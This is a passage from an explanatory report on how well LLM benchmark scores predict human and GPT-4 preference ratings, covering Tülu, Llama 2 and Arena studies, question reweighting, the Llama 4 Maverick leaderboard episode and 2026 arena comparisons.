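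Refusing to answer lowered a response's overall score far more than a factual error did. However, this estimate used the errors that crowd workers had marked, and they had missed most of them. Raters can't mark a response down for an error they don't notice, so the smaller penalty for errors doesn't show that they were indifferent to the truth.

### Prompts that favor one model over another

In the QLoRA ratings, changing the prompts reversed the order of Guanaco-65B and ChatGPT, even though GPT-4 was the judge both times. On the 80 Vicuna prompts, GPT-4's verdicts put Guanaco-65B 56 Elo points ahead of ChatGPT, an expected win rate of 58%. On 953 prompts from Open Assistant, ChatGPT led by 7 points and rose from fifth place to second. On the Vicuna prompts, human raters favored Guanaco-65B more strongly than GPT-4 did, giving it a lead of 107 points over ChatGPT, or an expected win rate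 of 65%.

Guanaco was trained on Open Assistant data, which should have made the Open Assistant prompts suit it, so familiarity alone doesn't explain the change. Those prompts were also more demanding, because they came in many languages and often continued a longer conversation. The Vicuna prompts were easy, and when every system can answer a set of prompts well, the verdicts depend more on presentation. But the researchers didn't isolate the reason for the change.

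Prompts also limit how much a difference in accuracy can affect a win rate. Suppose that a share $c$ of the prompts have answers a rater can check, that one model is wrong on $e$ more of those than another, and that raters notice a share $d$ of the errors. Even if every noticed error turns a certain win into a loss, the errors can't lower the win rate by more than

$$c \times e \times d$$

Classification and question answering made up about 18% of the prompts InstructGPT's customers submitted. If one model were wrong on an additional 30% of those prompts and raters noticed every error, its win rate would fall by at most 5.4 points. If raters noticed only a fifth of the errors, it would fall by about 1 point. The same difference in accuracy would produce a 30-point gap on a benchmark of only such questions. Benchmark scores and preference ratings can therefore disagree widely about two models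 even when both are accurate for the responses they cover.

The calculation oversimplifies in one respect, because open-ended requests can produce many false statements, as the how-to guides and product descriptions did. Raters find these harder to spot than a wrong answer to a short question, since they have to pick each one out of the text and look it up.

### When GPT-4's ratings match human ones

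Doostmohammadi and colleagues measured how closely automatic scores followed human judgements of correctness on 20 kinds of task. Because 56% of the human ratings tied, they used pairwise accuracy instead of ordinary correlations. Pairwise accuracy is the share of all response pairs that a metric and the human raters either put in the same order or both score as ties.

| Automatic score | All English tasks | Tasks with long answers |
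|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with a reference answer | 0.81 | 0.58 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.75 | 0.48 |
| BERTScore | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| GPT-4 without a reference answer | 0.62 | 0.50 |

BERTScore uses a smaller language model to compare the meaning of two texts. ROUGE-L is much simpler, but across all the English tasks it agreed with human ratings more closely than GPT-4 did without a reference answer. ROUGE-L worked well when the expected answer was short and badly when many answers could be right, as in writing a title for a text.

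GPT-4 tended to score responses too highly when it had no reference answer. It also sometimes missed what a task required. For example, when a task asked for a paraphrase with as many changes as possible, one model only replaced "bring" with "take" in a question about a mountain bike. GPT-4 often gave such responses full marks for correctness.

AlpacaEval and the Vicuna test ask GPT-4 to judge mostly open-ended responses without reference answers. Doostmohammadi and colleagues found that GPT-4 followed human ratings least well under this condition. The lowest ratings for templated models could still be right, because the study had GPT-4 score single responses for correctness, from models all trained on versions of Alpaca, and such responses are harder to tell apart than a one-word answer and an essay. The finding matters more for close rankings of chat models, where a few undetected errors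 could decide the order.

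## How well benchmark scores predict preference across many models

Changing the instruction data used on one base model can make benchmark scores and preference ratings diverge, but a stronger base model usually raises both. A comparison that mixes weak and strong models can therefore show a high correlation, even if the two measures rank models of similar strength differently.

### The same data on eight base models

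Wang and colleagues trained four sizes of LLaMA on Tülu's data mixture. They also trained two sizes of LLaMA-2, which Meta had pretrained on more text than LLaMA, as well as OPT and Pythia, two open models pretrained on much less.

| Base model | MMLU | Mean of five benchmarks | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 6.7B | 32.6 | 21.4 | 25.9% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 34.8 | 26.7 | 23.5% |
| LLaMA 7B | 44.8 | 36.2 | 48.6% |
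| LLaMA 13B | 49.3 | 42.9 | 56.5% |
| LLaMA 30B | 57.7 | 52.5 | 62.3% |
| LLaMA 65B | 59.2 | 55.7 | 61.8% |
| LLaMA-2 7B | 49.2 | 43.4 | 57.3% |
| LLaMA-2 13B | 52.3 | 50.7 | 64.0% |

From LLaMA 7B to LLaMA 65B, the MMLU score rose by 14 points and the win rate by 13. The win rate stopped rising at 30B, and the half-point drop from 30B to 65B is well within sampling error. More pretraining also helped. LLaMA 7B is about as large as Pythia but was trained on more than three times as much text, and it scored 10 points higher on MMLU and won twice as often.

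Across these eight models, the rank correlation between MMLU and win rate is 0.86. Across the twelve datasets at 13B, it was −0.14.

A larger base model barely improved the win rate for some datasets. Going from 7B to 13B raised it for all twelve, but only from 3.1% to 3.2% for FLAN V2, compared with 62.4% to 70.5% for ShareGPT. The 7B ShareGPT model won about as often as Tülu-65B, which has nearly ten times as many parameters. MMLU scores depended less on the dataset. Apart from the Self-Instruct model, all the 13B models scored within about 8 points of each other on MMLU, while the smallest and largest Tülu models were 14 points apart.

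### Restriction of range

A correlation usually falls when the things being compared become more alike, which statisticians call restriction of range. Let $r$ be the correlation between benchmark score and preference in a wide group of models. Let $u$ be the standard deviation of benchmark scores in a narrower group, divided by the standard deviation in the wide group. The correlation in the narrower group is then

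$$r' = \frac{u\,r}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + u^2 r^2}}$$

Suppose the correlation $r$ between benchmark scores and preference ratings is 0.9. Benchmark scores then account for 81% of the variation in preference ($0.9^2$), and everything else accounts for 19%. If the standard deviation of benchmark scores shrinks to 30% of its original value, the first part falls from 81 to $0.3^2 \times 81$, or 7.3, but the second stays at 19. Benchmark scores now account for 7.3 parts out of 26.3, and the correlation falls to the square root of that share, about 0.53, even though neither score has become less accurate.

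The formula applies to the ordinary (Pearson) correlation. It assumes that preference rises linearly with benchmark score, that the scatter around that line is the same for weak and strong models, and that the narrower group doesn't differ from the wide one in anything else that affects preference. It also treats the benchmark score as a perfect measure of ability. If both scores contain equal amounts of random error and the spread of ability shrinks to 30% of what it was, a correlation of 0.9 falls further, to 0.45.

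The Tülu results can test how much this explains. The standard deviation of MMLU scores is 9.7 points among the eight models in the table and 5.2 among the twelve 13B models, so $u$ is 0.54. Given the Pearson correlation of 0.95 among the eight, the formula predicts 0.85 among the twelve, but the actual correlation is 0.21.

Restriction of range also implies that win rates should vary less in the narrower group, but they vary more, with a standard deviation of 25 points among the twelve models and 16 among the eight. The groups are small, so these figures are rough, but they suggest that the third assumption fails. Changing the instruction data brought the models closer in ability, but it also gave them very different ways of answering, which affected GPT-4's choices much more than it affected MMLU scores.

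### Human ratings of four Llama 2 models

*Correlating and Predicting Human Evaluations of Language Models* (Schaeffer, Koura and colleagues, 2025) used human ratings instead of GPT-4's to study Meta's chat versions of Llama 2 with 7, 13, 34 and 70 billion parameters. Paid annotators compared each model's responses with those of GPT-3.5 on a scale from 1 to 7. At least three people judged each of 11,291 single exchanges and 2,081 longer conversations. The prompts included requests for a minestrone recipe and for a friendlier way to tell someone to stop parking in the writer's space.

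The researchers divided the ratings into 55 scores for different kinds of request and correlated them with 160 benchmark scores. Most of the correlations were strong. HellaSwag, Natural Questions, and parts of MMLU and BBH were among the best predictors. However, ratings on safety prompts, and on prompts meant to draw out dishonest or harmful answers, tended to fall as benchmark scores rose. Ratings for language assistance and open question answering were unrelated to most benchmarks, which surprised the researchers because some of the benchmarks test open question answering.

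They also tried to predict human ratings from benchmark scores. They fitted a linear regression to three of the models, used it to predict the ratings of the fourth, and repeated this with each model left out in turn. Most predictions were close to the actual ratings.

These results come from conditions that favor agreement. The four models differ mainly in size, so any two measures that improve with size will correlate. With only four models, a correlation has to exceed 0.95 to be unlikely to arise by chance. Two random rankings of four models match exactly one time in 24, which would give about 370 perfect matches by chance among the study's 8,800 pairs of scores. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that three dimensions capture the whole pattern of correlations, but three is the most that four models can produce.

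The researchers warn against drawing strong conclusions from such a small sample. Their study supports using benchmarks to predict which size of a model people will prefer, but it can't show whether benchmarks predict which of two models of the same size people will prefer when the models were tuned on different instruction data.

*On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges* (2025) covers a more varied group of 23 models. Those that ranked high on Chatbot Arena with style control generally did well on benchmarks too. The rank correlation with the Arena was 0.905 for Arena-Hard, which uses Arena prompts and an LLM judge. It rose to 0.946 when the researchers averaged each model's Arena-Hard rank with its rank on IFEval, which asks models to follow instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit. But every automatic test with an LLM judge matched the Arena less closely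 than its developers had reported at release, and AlpacaEval had one of the largest drops. Developers may have tuned newer models to these tests, or the newer models may be closer in quality.

### Reweighting benchmark questions

A low correlation between a benchmark and people's preferences may arise because the benchmark counts every question equally. Gutierrez, Schwarz and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences*, tested whether some questions predict preference better than others. They took the answers of 4,364 models to 21,065 questions from five benchmarks, including BBH and a harder version of MMLU called MMLU-Pro. Their method, BenchAlign, gives each question a weight and scores model $i$ as

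$$s_i = \sum_m w_m x_{i,m}$$

where $x_{i,m}$ is the model's result on question $m$ and $w_m$ is the weight. For each pair in which model $i$ is preferred to model $j$, training tries to reduce

$$\log\left(1 + e^{-(s_i - s_j)}\right)$$

This loss is 0.13 if model $i$ leads by 2 and 2.13 if it trails by 2. Training therefore raises the weights of questions that preferred models tend to get right and others tend to get wrong. The formula allows negative weights, so a correct answer can lower a model's score.

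The researchers learned the weights from smaller models and tested them on models with at least 70 billion parameters. The table gives rank correlations with four sets of preferences, each from a reward model that scored responses for helpfulness or honesty.

| Scoring method | Helpfulness (ArmoRM) | Helpfulness (GPT2) | Honesty (ArmoRM) | Honesty (DPA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All questions equal | 0.15 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
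| Best single task | 0.49 | 0.31 | 0.54 | 0.49 |
| Reweighted questions | 0.71 | 0.33 | 0.71 | 0.66 |

Reweighting helped a great deal in three of the four cases. In the fourth, where the original benchmarks had almost no relation to the preferences, it did no better than picking one suitable task.

The low correlations with equal weights are evidence against the idea that benchmarks predict preference well whenever there are many models. Restricting the test to very large models narrows the range of ability, but this doesn't fully explain the low correlations. With ArmoRM's helpfulness scores, the correlation was 0.33 for models with at least 30 billion parameters, but only 0.25 for the wider group with at least 13 billion.

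Reward models, rather than people, scored these models' responses to IFEval's 541 prompts, so reweighting would reproduce any bias in the reward models, including one toward longer responses. Gutierrez and colleagues also acknowledge that the method needs a reliable preference ranking to learn from, and that anyone who has one may not need the benchmark.

The prediction also needs a lot of data, about 1,000 models and 5,000 questions. Existing methods for finding the most informative questions cut the number of questions to 1,500 with little loss. As few as 20 models could be enough, but the researchers found the right 20 only by testing many groups to see which worked, and a developer couldn't do that in advance.

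### Two versions of Llama 4 Maverick

In April 2025, an unreleased version of Meta's new model Llama 4 Maverick reached second place on Chatbot Arena, by then called LMArena. The released version, which LMArena added a few days later, came 32nd, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025).

LMArena published more than 2,000 of the first version's comparisons, which showed long, heavily formatted answers with many emoticons. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), LMArena wrote that Meta should have made it clearer that this version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Meta had mentioned the difference only briefly in its announcement, where it attributed the Arena score of 1417 to an "experimental chat version" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

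Style control moved the experimental version only from second to fifth, so length and formatting, at least as the control measures them, don't account for most of its lead. The 30-place gap also sounds larger than it is, because neighboring models often had nearly the same scores.

The released version did fairly well on benchmarks. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, gave it 49 points on an index of seven tests, against 50 for GPT-4o and 53 for the leading model, DeepSeek V3. It ranked 15th of 101 models at release on the index in Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick*. These indexes cover different models from the Arena, so their ranks aren't directly comparable with Arena ranks. The scores don't cover the experimental version, so they can't show whether tuning it for preference made it less accurate.

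The benchmark scores depended on format, too. Artificial Analysis soon began to accept multiple-choice answers written as "The best answer is A", which raised Maverick's score by 1 point and the score of Scout, a smaller Llama 4 model, from 36 to 43.

### Private testing and training on Arena data

Maverick's experimental version was one of many that Meta had tried. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reports that Meta tested 27 private models on the Arena before Llama 4's release. LMArena let some companies test unreleased models without publishing the scores, so a company could try several and reveal only the best. Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the Arena, as the paper discloses.

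Choosing the highest of several scores inflates the result even if the models are identical, because each score includes random error. If that error has a standard deviation of 10 points in an Arena score, the highest-scoring of ten identical models will on average score about 15 points above its true level, and the highest-scoring of 27 about 20 points above it. If the variants also differ in quality, the company gains more, but part of that gain reflects a better model.

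Singh and colleagues tried this on the Arena itself by submitting two identical copies of one Cohere model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, a difference within the margin of error, yet four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

The paper gives inconsistent estimates of how much private testing could add, with a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. The first would require the variants' scores to have a standard deviation of about 65 points, and the second about 27. The smaller gain is more plausible for versions of one model.

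Access to Arena prompts may matter as well. Of the prompts from December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January 2025. Singh and colleagues fine-tuned a 7B model three times, changing only the share of Arena conversations in the training data. On Arena-Hard, the model won 23.5% of comparisons with Llama 3.1 8B when the share was zero, 42.7% when it was 30%, and 49.9% when it was 70%. Its MMLU scores did not improve and were 66.5, 64.4 and 65.9, respectively.

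As in several comparisons from 2023, more chat data greatly increased the win rate but didn't improve the MMLU score. Singh and colleagues interpret this as a sign of overfitting to the Arena, but Arena conversations may just be good training data for chat, as WildChat was for *Olmo 3*. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because Arena-Hard takes its prompts from the Arena and uses GPT-4o as its judge. A second preference test with prompts from another source could have distinguished between them.

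### Arena and benchmark ranks in 2026

By 2026, the leading models had similar benchmark scores and similar human preference ratings. *LivingArena* (2026) lists MMLU-Pro results and Chatbot Arena scores from June 10, 2026, and five models appear in both lists.

| Model | MMLU-Pro | Arena score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 94.2 | 1474 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 93.8 | 1492 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.4 | 1498 |
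| DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview | 91.5 | 1457 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 88.7 | 1471 |

The rank correlation is 0.5, which means very little with five models. Less than 6 points separate the models on MMLU-Pro, and the 41-point range in Arena scores means the top model should beat the bottom one only 56% of the time. With models this close, a disagreement between the two rankings is unsurprising.

Adjusting for style doesn't necessarily bring preference rankings closer to benchmark rankings. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) analyzed 137,293 votes from Compar:IA, an arena run by the French government. Adjusting for formatting, length and language moved 36 of 116 models by at least ten places, but comparisons with outside benchmarks gave no sign that the adjusted ranking measured capability better. The researchers recommend publishing both the adjusted and unadjusted rankings.

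*RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the closest recent equivalent to the Tülu study, and it includes the human votes that Tülu's dataset comparison lacked. Ten AI systems each spent up to six days turning the same NVIDIA base model into an assistant, using data and training methods they chose themselves. The researchers tested the ten assistants on 20 benchmarks and had people compare their answers without seeing the models' names.

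To combine the benchmarks, they measured how far each assistant had moved from the base model towards NVIDIA's own instruction-tuned version:

$$g = 100 \times \frac{s - s_{\text{base}}}{s_{\text{NVIDIA}} - s_{\text{base}}}$$

Here $s$ is a benchmark score, and an assistant's overall progress is its median $g$ on 12 benchmarks. The best assistant, which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra trained, reached a median $g$ of 76.

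Progress and human ratings had a rank correlation of 0.73, much higher than the 0.18 between the benchmark mean and GPT-4's win rates in the Tülu study, even though both studies held the base model fixed. All ten systems used public instruction data to try to make a general assistant, so none produced a model as one-sided as one trained only on FLAN V2. Agreement still depended on the benchmark. WildBench, which uses chat prompts and an LLM judge, had a correlation of 0.95 with the human ratings, but the assistant with the best score on the AIME 2026 mathematics contest ranked eighth of ten in those ratings.

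The systems then had three more days to improve their assistants, using the votes from the first round. With style control, eight of the ten assistants rose in the human ratings relative to NVIDIA's version, but their benchmark scores barely changed. The correlation between the change in rating and the change in benchmark score was −0.19, which is indistinguishable from zero with ten assistants. Each change is the difference between two uncertain scores, so when most changes are small, much of the measured difference is noise.

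Some of the large changes had identifiable causes. The assistant trained by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash gained the most in the human ratings, and its median answer grew from 61 to 508 tokens. The one trained by MiniMax M3.1 Flash lost 18 points of benchmark progress, mostly because many of its answers no longer ended in a form the scoring programs could read.
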